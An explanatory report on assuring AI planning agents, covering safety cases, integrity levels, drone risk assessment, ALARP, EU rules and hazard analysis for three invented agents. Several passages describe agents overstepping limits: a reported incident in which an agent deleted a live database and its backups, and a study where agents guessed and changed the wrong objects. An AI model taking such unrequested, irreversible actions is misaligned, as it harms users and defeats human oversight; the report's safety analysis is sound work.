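# Assuring AI planning agents in civilian use: safety cases, testing and human oversight

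## What a planning agent is and what it means to assure one

A planning agent is an AI system that receives a goal and then chooses and carries out its own steps towards it. Some planning agents are physical machines, such as a robot that tidies a home or a vehicle that moves goods. Others are only software, such as a program that keeps a company's web service running. Assurance means giving other people justified confidence that such a system is safe enough for a stated use. Those people, such as a buyer, a regulator, an insurer or the manager who signs off the release, did not build the system and have good reason not to take the builder's word that it is safe.

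Engineers have long done this work for aircraft, railways and medical devices, and much of what they learned applies to planning agents. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Safety of Autonomy* that established principles, such as looking for any single fault that could make a whole system fail, still apply to autonomous systems. They argue that the methods need additions where a machine takes over decisions that people used to make.

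### Sense, understand, decide, act

McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous system as a loop of four steps. The system first senses its surroundings, for example by measuring air pressure with a barometer. It then understands them by inferring something more abstract from the measurements, such as altitude from pressure, after correcting for temperature and weather. The measurements and inferences together make up its world model, a continually updated picture of where it is and what is around it. Next, it decides on a course of action that serves its purpose, and then it acts. The action changes the world, and the next round of sensing picks up the change. A fruit-picking robot, for example, repeats the loop until it has picked all the ripe raspberries.

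Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) distinguish understanding from deciding in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, which sets out an eight-stage method for building the safety argument. In their example, a mobile robot uses understanding to detect an object ahead, then decides whether to slow down or steer round it. Misunderstanding the world may be the cause of an accident, but in their analysis the decision determines whether the outcome is safe. A robot with perfect perception therefore still needs checking, because it can detect the object and choose badly.

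Software agents follow the same loop with different parts. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical guidelines, describes an AI agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the software that equips the model with tools. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop for agents that write and run code: the model proposes a command, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. The returned text takes the place of the barometer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent's plan as the sequence of actions it commits to executing.

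A planning agent carries out the choices it makes, whether it makes them with a generative model, another kind of machine learning or ordinary software. A chatbot that only suggests commands for a person to type becomes a planning agent once it has permission to run them.

A welding robot in a car factory, by contrast, repeats one path inside a cage. An engineer can list every movement beforehand, and the cage keeps people out. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI models can spot unsafe actions by household robots, describes the shift from hard-coded industrial tasks like this to planning in unstructured places. The absence of a driver is only part of the difficulty. London's Docklands Light Railway is an autonomous system, as McDermid and colleagues point out, and it has a good safety record. Physical barriers control access to the tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic,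 so a train has few choices to make and rarely meets anything unexpected.

### Three invented agents

The home robot fetches and tidies in an 80-year-old woman's flat. Its goal is whatever she asks for, such as clearing the table or bringing her glasses. It has a wheeled base, one arm with a gripper, cameras and a microphone, and it can open cupboards and switch kitchen appliances on and off. The woman has a cat, a carer who comes each morning, and a three-year-old grandson who visits at weekends.

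The warehouse robot's goal is to bring the right shelf of goods to the right packing station on time. It has a wheeled base that lifts and carries a loaded shelf, a laser scanner and a link to the order system, and it can open the roller doors between halls. It works around trained staff on foot, forklift drivers and, occasionally, an untrained lorry driver who has come in from the loading bay.

The software agent maintains a booking service that four hundred dental practices use. Its goal is to keep the service running and up to date. It can run commands on the servers, change the code, release new versions and access the live database. Its actions can affect the engineer on call, the receptionists at the practices and the patients whose records are in the database, though none of them are physically near it. Most of the patients don't know it exists.

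### Why planning makes assurance harder

An inspector can read the program of a welding robot that repeats fixed motions and watch the machine do everything it will ever do. A warehouse robot plans as it works, so its route on a busy afternoon, with one aisle blocked and two orders late, does not exist until the robot produces it. A tester can therefore check only a sample of the robot's plans, and has to argue from that sample about the plans that were not tested.

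Checking each step separately doesn't solve this problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of ways to specify, verify and enforce safe plans, warns of effects that are "individually plausible yet collectively catastrophic". Suppose the software agent deletes old backups to free disk space and restructures the database an hour later. Either step might be routine maintenance, but together they leave no way to recover the database if the restructuring goes wrong. A filter that checks one command at a time could pass both. The survey attributes the problem to language models producing plans by statistical pattern matching rather than sound logical inference. That description is open to dispute, but the problem for assurance would remain even if a planner's logic were flawless, because it would still produce plans that nobody had read in advance, from incomplete instructions.

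Instructions are nearly always incomplete. In McDermid and colleagues' example, a person driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, using an understanding of the world that a machine does not have. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), which tests agents on what users leave unsaid, notes that real tasks often depend on unstated constraints. For example, the instruction "clear the table" does not mention that the pill box stays where it is. *TaskGround* (2026), a study of how household robots interpret requests, warns that misreading an ambiguous request can lead to unsafe actions around fragile objects, pets, children and older adults.

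Ji and colleagues measured how software agents handle such gaps. They took 69 routine jobs from the running of web services, such as deleting a stale branch of code or silencing an alert, and wrote each instruction in 32 versions. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target ("the old one" could match several things), and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared live system. The tools, the surroundings and the correct answer stayed the same. A script compared the system before and after each run. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted crossed at least one boundary, meaning that the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required. (The paper's abstract gives the same range for all runs, not just those in which the agent acted.) Of the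 three factors, vagueness about the target did the most to make agents change the wrong object. Agents were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would be far-reaching.

These percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers had switched off the step at which a person confirms each action and had deliberately made 31 of the 32 versions differ from the fully explicit one. But the agents could have stopped to ask, and they mostly guessed. Ji and colleagues connect this pattern to a reported 2026 incident at a company called PocketOS. An agent working on a task for the staging environment, a practice copy of the service, acted on the live service instead. It deleted the production database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the service.

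The remaining difficulty is dealing with situations the designers failed to foresee. Hawkins and colleagues observe that older systems often depend on a human operator for this, while an autonomous system has to do it alone. A forklift driver who meets a child in the aisle stops, even though no rule in the handbook mentions children. A warehouse robot stops only if its design covers that case or a more general one that includes it. A company can have a person watch the robot and intervene. Hawkins and colleagues allow for this, but ask developers to define how responsibility is divided between the person and the machine. Human supervision also uses some of the labour that the agent was meant to save.

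### The basic terms

The UK's Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) defines a **hazard** as "a potential source of harm". Its *Risk Lexicon* (2021) notes that this definition is broad, including products, substances, premises and activities. A kitchen knife on the worktop becomes a hazard if the home robot might carry it past the grandson. *SPOC* (2026), a benchmark for household planning, sorts common hazards into fire, fluid, injury, object damage and pollution.

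ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. Anyone assuring the software agent has to count a deleted patient record as harm, even if it is debatable whether the record is damaged property, because lost data and interrupted services are the main harms the agent could cause.

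**Risk** combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The likelihood depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm once it happens. The warehouse robot would cause much the same injury if it ran over a foot anywhere in the building, but the risk is far lower in an aisle closed to people than beside a packing station.

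ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some risk. They define tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Whether a system is safe enough is therefore partly a social judgement, which measurement alone cannot settle. It also depends on the setting, because a warehouse can train its staff and make them wear protective boots, but these precautions won't work for a system used around three-year-olds.

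The **operating domain** is the stated conditions (places, people, tools, data) in which the developer claims the agent is safe. For the warehouse robot, it might be the two indoor halls with dry floors and working lights, but not the yard outside. Hawkins and colleagues call this the "operational domain model", and writers on driverless cars call it the "operational design domain". A safety claim means little without a stated domain. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot in a retirement home, which might be physically identical to one in a factory but involve different hazards and need different precautions.

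A **safety case** sets out the reasons for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, and backs each reason with evidence. For example, part of a safety case might argue that a warehouse robot will not injure a person who steps into its path, because it detects people at four metres and stops within two. The evidence would be detection trials and braking tests with a full load. Critics can then question specific points, such as whether the detection trials included someone crouching or whether the braking tests were done on a wet floor.

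**Human oversight** means the arrangements that let a person understand, approve, correct or stop what the agent does. NIST gives approvals for consequential actions as an example. The software agent might restart a server by itself but wait for the on-call engineer's approval before deleting any data.

### Laws, standards, guidance and certificates

A legislature makes laws, which bind whoever falls under them, and often leaves a ministry or agency to write the detailed regulations. The US definition of artificial intelligence is a law that Congress enacted in 2021, and Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces it. The definition covers machine-based systems that perceive an environment, turn what they perceive into models, and use those models to formulate options, which is close to the first three steps of the cycle. A program that only makes recommendations is AI under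 the statute but is not a planning agent.

An executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, this applies to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* reports that the order defines SI as covering the technologies already in the statutory definition of AI, so the new name implies no particular level of ability, and an "SI system" in a federal report may be quite modest.

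A standard is a technical document that interested parties have agreed on. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies whose technical committees normally draft international standards. Following a standard is generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In practice, standards and regulations are often linked, because a manufacturer can use a standard for its type of product to show that it complies with regulations.

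Guidance is advice, and anyone with the expertise can issue it. NIST issues it as a government agency, while Hawkins and colleagues work from a university and label their document "guidance only". Their document uses "shall" for what a team must do if it claims to follow the method, but no team has to adopt the method.

A certificate is a statement by a regulator or certification body that a product, or sometimes an organisation, met particular requirements when examined. In some industries, the regulator issues one only after accepting a safety case. The first thing to check is which version was examined, for which use and against which requirements. For example, a certificate for the electrical safety of the home robot's charger is not evidence that the robot will handle a knife safely.

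### The order of work

Assurance starts with the agent's harm potential, which is the worst harm it could plausibly cause in its setting, judged by how severe it would be, how many people it would affect and whether it could be undone. This determines how much evidence of safety to require. The team then defines the operating domain, looks for hazards within it and designs limits so that a wrong plan does little damage. Next, the team tests the agent with those limits in place and decides what people must approve, monitor or be able to stop. Finally, the team writes the safety case, and someone with no stake in the outcome evaluates it.

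Teams usually go through this process more than once. Hawkins and colleagues build repetition into their method because a design choice may create a hazard that the first search could not have found, and the team must then review everything that followed that search. The method covers only the period before the agent goes into use. Somebody still has to keep the safety case accurate afterwards, when the software agent gets a new model, the warehouse opens a third hall, or the grandson learns to climb onto the worktop.

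## Setting the level of assurance by the harm the agent could do

Proving safety takes time and money, so a team has to decide how much proof an agent needs before collecting any. Engineers in machinery, chemical plants and aviation have made that decision for decades by estimating the harm that could follow if a protection fails, turning the estimate into a grade, and looking up what the grade requires.

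### Integrity levels and failure rates

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. Its grades apply to a safety function, which is one job a system must do to prevent harm, such as stopping the warehouse robot when a person steps in front of it. The team estimates how often the dangerous event would happen without the function and how bad it would be. It then works out how dependable the function must be to make the risk tolerable, and expresses this as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4.

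For a function that acts continuously or more than once a year, each level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures. For one that acts less often, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed. ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, also uses failures per hour but divides the range into five performance levels, a to e.

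| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849-1 | Average time between failures at the worst permitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | no level | a | 1 year |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | b | 11 years |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | c | 38 years |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | d | 114 years |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e | 1,140 years |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | no level | 11,400 years |

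The last column assumes one machine that runs continuously. An operator with fifty warehouse robots running day and night, each barely meeting level d, should expect a dangerous failure somewhere in the fleet about every two years. Injuries should be rarer, because a failed brake hurts someone only if a person is in the way.

Failure rates are a suitable measure for parts that wear out, but design mistakes don't occur at a steady rate, so IEC 61508 also sets requirements for the quality of the design process and for backup components. A planner's bad decisions are much more like design mistakes than like worn brakes, and demonstrating safety integrity level 3 (SIL 3) for the planner by testing alone would take an impractical number of hours. Engineers therefore usually assign the integrity level to a simpler system that works alongside the planner, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes.

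### The machinery risk graph

ISO 13849-1 includes a procedure, the risk graph, for choosing the performance level. The team judges the hazard's severity, exposure and avoidability. Severity is either slight (an injury that normally heals) or serious (permanent injury or death). Exposure is either rare and brief, or frequent or long. Avoidability is whether a person has a realistic chance of getting out of the way.

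A serious hazard starts at level e and a slight one at level c. Rare exposure and a realistic chance of avoiding the harm each lower the level by one step. A press therefore needs a level e safety function if it could crush a hand, a worker reaches into it all day, and it closes too fast to dodge. If the worker reached in only once a month, level d would be enough.

Two people can disagree about any of the three judgements, but the graph lets them identify which one. Its main limitation for planning agents is that it has no entry for the number of people harmed. This matters little for a press with one operator, but a great deal for a robot that might start a fire in a block of flats.

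### How drone regulators combine two risks

Drone regulators assess the risk of the flight rather than of the aircraft. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation authorities, sets out a ten-step method for this in its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* adapts the method for Britain as one accepted way of meeting the legal duty to assess risk.

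Every drone flight has the same safety target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, which is comparable with crewed aviation. But a drone that falls on a city is much more likely to hit someone than one that falls on a moor, so an operator flying over a city has to show that its drone goes out of control less often.

The first step is to describe the operation. Suppose a delivery drone is 2.5 metres across, has a top speed of 30 metres per second, and flies over a suburb with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre. Second, the operator uses the drone's size, its speed and the highest population density below it to find a ground risk class, which is 6 in this case. Third, the operator subtracts points for protections, and each point represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. One point comes off if people are mostly under roofs that the drone couldn't break through.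 Another comes off if the drone has a parachute of medium robustness, but a parachute of low robustness doesn't count. With both reductions, the drone is in class 4.

Steps four to six deal with collisions in the air. The operator assigns the flight an air risk class from a to d, based on how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft, and may lower the class by restricting when and where the drone flies. Depending on the final class, the operator may also need a way to detect and avoid other aircraft. Suppose the suburban flight ends up in class b.

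The seventh step combines the two classes into a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI. Ground class 4 and air class b give level III. Without the points for roofs and the parachute, the ground class would have stayed at 6 and the level would have been V. In JARUS's table, each class corresponds to a minimum level and the higher of the two applies, so air class d gives level VI even over empty ground.

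Step eight covers what happens if the drone leaves its approved area. The operator looks at the surrounding land, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed or five kilometres, whichever is greater. The more people live there, the stronger the containment must be, but a higher SAIL reduces this requirement. For an eight-metre drone beside an area with up to 5,000 people per square kilometre, an operation at SAIL I or II needs high containment, while one at SAIL IV needs only low containment.

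In step nine the level determines how robust each of 17 safety objectives, such as crew training, maintenance and design for bad weather, must be. At level I the operator doesn't have to show the regulator anything for nine of them, and the other eight need only low robustness. At level VI sixteen need high robustness and one needs medium. Some requirements rise at lower levels than others. At level III, for example, operating procedures already need high robustness, but the operator doesn't yet have to show that essential components meet an airworthiness design standard. The tenth step is to assemble the evidence.

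Robustness depends on how much a measure reduces risk and how certain that reduction is, and the lower of the two sets the rating. At low assurance, the applicant declares that the measure works, and the regulator may ask for the evidence. At medium assurance, the applicant submits evidence, typically from tests or previous operations. At high assurance, a competent third party, which can be the regulator, verifies the claim. A parachute that only its owner has checked therefore has low robustness and receives no points, even if it works very well.

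### As low as reasonably practicable

Meeting a target isn't always enough. British law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call a risk that meets this test ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). Some risks are too great to accept whatever the benefit. Below that limit, the employer must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The test goes back to the 1949 court case *Edwards v. National Coal Board*.

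"Grossly" makes the test stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a second scanner for each of twenty warehouse robots would cost £40,000 in total, and the team expects the scanners to reduce the chance of a serious foot injury over the robots' lifetime by ten percentage points. If the team values preventing that injury at £200,000, the expected benefit is £20,000. The scanners cost twice their expected benefit, so they would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. A safety engineer in Britain would probably still have to fit them, because two to one is hard to call gross disproportion.

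There is no agreed ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, and the value placed on an injury is also disputable. Under the test, a team still can't stop at the minimum when a cheap improvement is available, but it can justify refusing a precaution that would be very expensive and make almost no difference.

### How EU law sorts products

EU law uses classes partly to decide when a manufacturer may assess its own product. Under the AI Act of 2024, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It can have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or it can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where product law requires an outside body to assess that product. High-risk systems must meet requirements including those on risk management, documentation and, under Article 14, human oversight.

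The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The Machinery Regulation applies to machines that reach the market from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that the old directive covers machines that reach it before then, with no overlap. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* summarises the six categories that need outside assessment. Four are conventional hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The fifth is safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and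 the sixth is machinery with such systems built in. Manufacturers of most other machines can assess conformity themselves.

A warehouse robot that uses a conventional laser scanner to detect people and stop for them would probably avoid compulsory outside assessment. If a machine-learning system recognises the person and triggers the stop, the manufacturer may need an outside assessor. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a system that learns in the factory and never changes afterwards.

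Before the 2026 amendments, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation would both have applied to high-risk AI in machinery. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to Section B products, mainly the classification rule and some provisions on testing and amending other laws. Instead, the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, authorities will presume that a manufacturer who follows the AI Act's standards meets the corresponding machinery requirements. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should in principle not need a separate AI Act assessment.

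Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the removal of machinery from Section A "so concerning" because AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards. But the Omnibus requires protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether workers lose any of it depends on what the Commission writes. There could also be an awkward period from January 2027 when outside bodies assess machine-learning safety functions before the additional AI requirements apply.

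Industry associations wanted the outside assessments delayed until at least 24 months after the Commission finishes its guidance on the subject. The European Trade Union Confederation opposed the delay, and the Omnibus's amendments to the Machinery Regulation don't include it.

The Omnibus also narrowed what counts as a safety component. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or performance is not one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Under this wording, the warehouse robot's route planner is a safety component if a bad route could injure someone despite the scanner, but not if the scanner will stop the robot whatever route it takes. The manufacturer can therefore change the planner's legal class by changing the equipment around it.

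### Grading the two robots

The warehouse robot can crush a person with a loaded shelf, so the possible injury is rated serious. Packing staff work near it all day, but they are trained and the robot moves at walking pace, so they can usually step aside. On the ISO 13849 risk graph, frequent exposure to a serious injury that people can avoid requires performance level d. The untrained lorry driver may freeze or step the wrong way, but he is rarely there, and rare exposure with little chance of avoidance also requires level d. If drivers walked through the hall every day, the required level would rise to e. Keeping them out with a locked gate at the loading bay might cost less than upgrading the robots.

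The home robot is much lighter but needs a higher level. A push that would annoy a warehouse worker could break an 80-year-old woman's hip, so the severity is again serious. She lives with the robot and can't move quickly out of its way. All three judgements are therefore unfavourable, and the function that stops the arm or base before it hits her needs level e. Her grandson's case alone would give level d, because he is exposed only on weekend visits but, at three years old, can't be expected to avoid a moving knife.

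The manufacturer could lower the home robot's grade by making the arm so slow and weak that contact causes a bruise at most. A slight injury, combined with frequent exposure and little chance of avoiding the hazard, gives level c. The manufacturer would need evidence that the arm can't knock a frail person off balance, and the argument fails whenever the gripper holds a knife or a pan of hot water. The cooker is a separate hazard because a fire could spread to the neighbours, who aren't included in the graph. The simplest remedy is to remove the robot's ability to switch on the hob.

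These are judgements about invented machines, and a real team would examine many more hazards. But they show why weight and power are poor guides to the harm a machine could do, because the heavy machine works among trained adults who can avoid it, while the light one is used around people who can't.

### Grading the software agent

Software agents have no accepted numerical scale like the one in IEC 61508, partly because hours are a poor unit for measuring their failures. An agent may run three commands in one hour and three thousand in the next. The rate of mistakes also depends heavily on how the instructions are worded, as Ji and colleagues found, and a new model could change it again.

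The harm is also hard to measure. JARUS count only deaths of people not involved in the flight, partly because most countries record deaths reliably. Their method leaves out privacy, financial loss and damage to critical infrastructure, and most of the harm the dental booking agent could do is of this kind. There is no agreed way to compare the severity of a leaked patient record with that of an afternoon of missed appointments.

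Teams have to use descriptive factors instead, as Singapore's framework for AI agents does. Four are particularly useful:

- **Reversibility.** Restarting a server does no lasting damage. Deleting the database does, if the agent can also delete the backups, as reportedly happened at PocketOS. Leaked records can't be made private again, so even an agent that only reads data can do permanent harm.
- **Number of people affected.** If each of the four hundred practices has 5,000 patients, one mistake could affect two million people.
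- **Access.** The agent's permissions put almost the whole service within its reach.
- **Speed of spread.** If a release reaches every practice within minutes, the damage may be complete before the on-call engineer has opened a laptop.

No formula combines these factors. It makes sense to grade the agent by the worst thing it could do that nothing outside it would prevent. Averaging the factors would be a mistake, because a thousand harmless restarts don't make up for one deletion that nobody can undo. The dental agent, as described, belongs in the highest grade.

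The company could lower the grade without changing the model by keeping the backups under an account that the agent can't use, sending each release to five practices first, and giving the agent a copy of the database with names and medical details removed. The worst plausible mistake would then disrupt five practices for an afternoon, so a middle grade would be reasonable.

The AI Act would probably not class this agent as high-risk, because it isn't a safety component and maintaining a booking service isn't among the listed uses. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes describing which technologies an assessment body is competent to judge. A company that relied on the legal class alone could conclude that an agent able to erase two million records needs little checking.

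### What a higher grade changes

A team can put physical and software agents on one rough scale. The three grades below are working categories that no standard prescribes. The failure targets for robots come from ISO 13849-1, and the assessor row follows the assurance levels in SORA. The other entries are judgements.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure target for a robot's safety function | Level a or b | Level c or d | Level e |
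| Failure target for a software agent | Staff can undo any mistake the same day | No mistake reaches beyond a small group of users | No single failure leads to irreversible harm |
| Independence of the assessor | The development team declares that the agent is safe | Someone outside the team examines the evidence | An outside body with no stake in the result verifies the evidence |
| Depth of evidence | A list of hazards and basic tests | Tests across the operating domain and records of supervised use | The same, plus deliberate attempts to cause failures and a detailed review of the design |
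| Freedom to act alone | Acts alone, and staff check the logs later | Acts alone within a list of permitted actions | Irreversible actions need a person's approval or a separate mechanism that can block them |

The warehouse robot rates medium on this scale, while the home robot and the software agent rate high until someone restricts them. A law can still require more assurance than the grade indicates, as with a warehouse robot that relies on machine learning to detect people.

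The table also shows what a team can drop. Paying an outside body to assess an agent that renames photo files on one person's laptop would be a waste, provided the originals are safe elsewhere, but somebody still has to write down why the worst outcome is minor. JARUS similarly lets an operator skip the whole method when the regulator has decided that the drone is harmless, meaning that the worst credible outcome is negligible or minor.

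### Can a general-purpose agent have a grade?

One objection is that setting assurance by potential harm assumes the agent has a known job. An industrial press has one function, but the same general-purpose agent can write a birthday message and change a company's payroll. If the harm it could do depends on what the next user asks for, nobody can grade that harm in advance.

A common view is that an agent's permissions determine how much harm it can do. An agent without payroll access can't change the payroll, however capable its model is. Drone regulation supports this view, because JARUS requires much more proof for a flight over a large city near an airport than for the same aircraft at a closed test range. The level of assurance depends on the agent's setting and access, so the same model can need a different level in each company that uses it.

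The reply works only if the permissions actually limit what the agent can do. An instruction telling the agent not to touch the live database doesn't remove its access. The agent may misread the instruction, or mistake the live database for the practice copy. Withholding the password is a much better limit, but it can still fail if someone leaves the password in a file the agent can read. SORA's containment step is a useful precedent. The operator must consider the people outside the approved area, because the drone might get out, and the containment has to be stronger where there are more of them.

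An agent's permissions can allow more harm than they appear to. An agent that can only send email can ask the finance department to make a payment. One that can only propose code can cause an outage if an engineer approves its changes without reading them. The team therefore has to grade the agent by all the harm its permissions could lead to, including harm through other people's actions. If an agent can run any command on a machine that holds customer data and is connected to the internet, its permissions rule out very little, and the team should assign the highest grade until it has taken some of that access away.

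## Defining where the agent may act and finding its hazards

Once a team knows how much evidence an agent needs, it has to work out what could go wrong. Hawkins and colleagues describe this work in the first two stages of SACE, the University of York's guidance for autonomous systems, last revised in July 2026. The other six stages cover the rules the system must follow, its safety requirements, its design, the failures the design introduces, operation outside its operating domain, and verification. Each stage ends with a written argument that becomes part of the safety case.

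SACE runs alongside a company's ordinary safety process, so the team still has to use that process to look for conventional hazards, such as an overheating battery. The guidance covers one system at a time, and the team must decide what counts as "sufficiently safe" before the third stage.

### Describing the job and the place

The team starts from a Concept Definition, a record of what users want from the system. It then writes an Autonomous Capabilities Definition, which separates what the machine does by itself from what people do. In the guidance's example, an office delivery robot carries packages but relies on a person to load them safely. For the home robot, the team might specify that the carer fills the pill box and the robot never opens it.

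The second document, the Operational Domain Model, describes the operating domain. Deciding how much detail to include is difficult. In one of the guidance's examples, the model of an office lists "doors". Some sensors, such as laser scanners, can't detect a see-through door, so a robot that stops for every wooden door might drive into a glass one. The model therefore has to state what the doors are made of. Similarly, the model for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area should list children and adults separately rather than just "people".

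Too much detail makes the analysis unmanageable. Five kinds of door, four floor surfaces, three levels of lighting and six kinds of people give 360 combinations. A sensible rule is to add a distinction only if it could change what the machine detects, what it should do, or how badly it could hurt someone, which the colour of a door rarely does. For the dental software agent, "database" is too broad a term, as "door" is, because the live database and the practice copy accept the same commands but only the live one holds real patients' records.

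The model also has to include people and things that have no part in the job, such as a cat in a flat or a lorry driver in a warehouse. The team records its check of the model's scope and detail in a Domain Model Validation Report.

The Operating Scenarios Definition comes third. A scenario is a sequence of events in a particular setting, such as a robot and an office worker approaching the same corner from opposite directions. People with relevant experience review the scenarios, sometimes using simulations, and the team can compare them with records from machines already in use. The team records the results in an Operating Scenarios Validation Report. The first stage ends with the Operating Context Assurance Argument, which sets out why the domain and the scenarios are complete and correct enough to support safe operation.

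"Complete" cannot be taken literally, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a city street or in a flat with a three-year-old. Some scenarios will fall inside the domain without anyone having identified them, so the developer will be claiming that the agent is safe in situations that nobody has assessed or designed protections for. For example, the grandson might hide under the tablecloth while the robot is clearing the table. The home robot's domain includes the grandson, the table and the cloth, so the robot would not detect the situation as outside its domain.

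Reviews and field records can reduce the number of unidentified scenarios but can't show that none remain. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want the system to be able to adapt safely to unplanned events. A rule such as slowing down near anything that moves unexpectedly would protect the grandson even though nobody had thought of the tablecloth.

### Finding the dangerous decisions

In the second stage, the team marks where each scenario starts and ends and breaks it into steps. At some steps the machine needs a fact, which the team writes as a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is an obstacle ahead. At others, called decision points, the machine has to choose what to do. The team lists the options at each decision point and considers each one against both what is true and what the machine believes.

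The guidance gives this extract for a robot following a planned path:

| Is there an object in the path? | Does the robot believe there is? | What the robot does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Continues more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | Yes | Goes round the object | Safe |
| Yes | Yes | Stops and waits | The robot may cause an obstruction |
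| Yes | No | Continues at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | No | Continues more slowly | Less severe collision |
| Yes | No | Goes round the object | Not possible |
| Yes | No | Stops and waits | The robot may cause an obstruction |
| No | No | Continues at the same speed | Safe |

The robot causes the collision in the first row by choosing badly, so a better sensor would not prevent it. Stopping can also be unsafe for a warehouse robot, for example, by blocking a fire exit.

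The extract leaves out false alarms, where the robot believes in an object that isn't there. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) includes them in a similar table for delivery robots approaching a blind corner. It marks a sudden stop for a corner that doesn't exist as potentially unsafe. In a comparable example from the guidance, a car brakes at a roundabout for a cyclist who isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it.

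The team then considers how severe each outcome would be, which can vary greatly for the same mistake. In the guidance's example, if the robot fails to detect a person standing still and continues at full speed, an adult might get a bruise or a cut, while a small child might get broken bones. This is another reason to list children separately in the domain model, since a team that wrote only "people" would probably have recorded only the minor injuries. A wet floor can also make an injury worse by reducing the robot's braking.

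The team records all of this in the Decision Analysis Report, then extracts the dangerous combinations into a Hazardous Scenarios Definition. Each entry gives the scenario, the relevant state of the surroundings and the decision. For example, a robot is following its planned path, a stationary object is in the way, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The entry omits the robot's estimate of its surroundings, because a wrong estimate is only one possible cause of the decision. An insulin pump could correctly measure a patient's rising blood sugar and still leave the dose unchanged.

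The last two documents are a Hazardous Scenarios Validation Report, which records an independent review or further analysis, and a Hazardous Scenarios Assurance Argument, which sets out why the list is good enough.

Osborne and colleagues tried their version of this analysis on robots that deliver packages in a three-storey university building. They derived 32 safety requirements, three of them for the building's control system. They also carried out a full HAZOP (hazard and operability study), an older technique that applies prompts such as "late" or "more" to every step. It produced 834 lines of analysis but no further requirements for the robots. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own method on one kind of robot in a building they could control. They also warn that omissions from the domain model can hide critical interactions.

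### Unsafe commands when nothing has broken

The decision table shows which choices are dangerous, but it includes little about timing or the people who share control with the machine. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) covers both. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, diagrams who or what gives commands and receives feedback, identifies unsafe commands, and then looks for their causes.

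A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the warehouse robot's brakes, they are:

- **The command is missing.** The robot doesn't brake when a packer steps in front of it.
- **The command itself causes the hazard.** The robot brakes hard while turning with a tall load, and the shelf tips over.
- **The timing or order is wrong.** The robot brakes for the packer, but half a second too late.
- **The command ends too soon or lasts too long.** The robot releases its brakes on a slope before it has come to rest.

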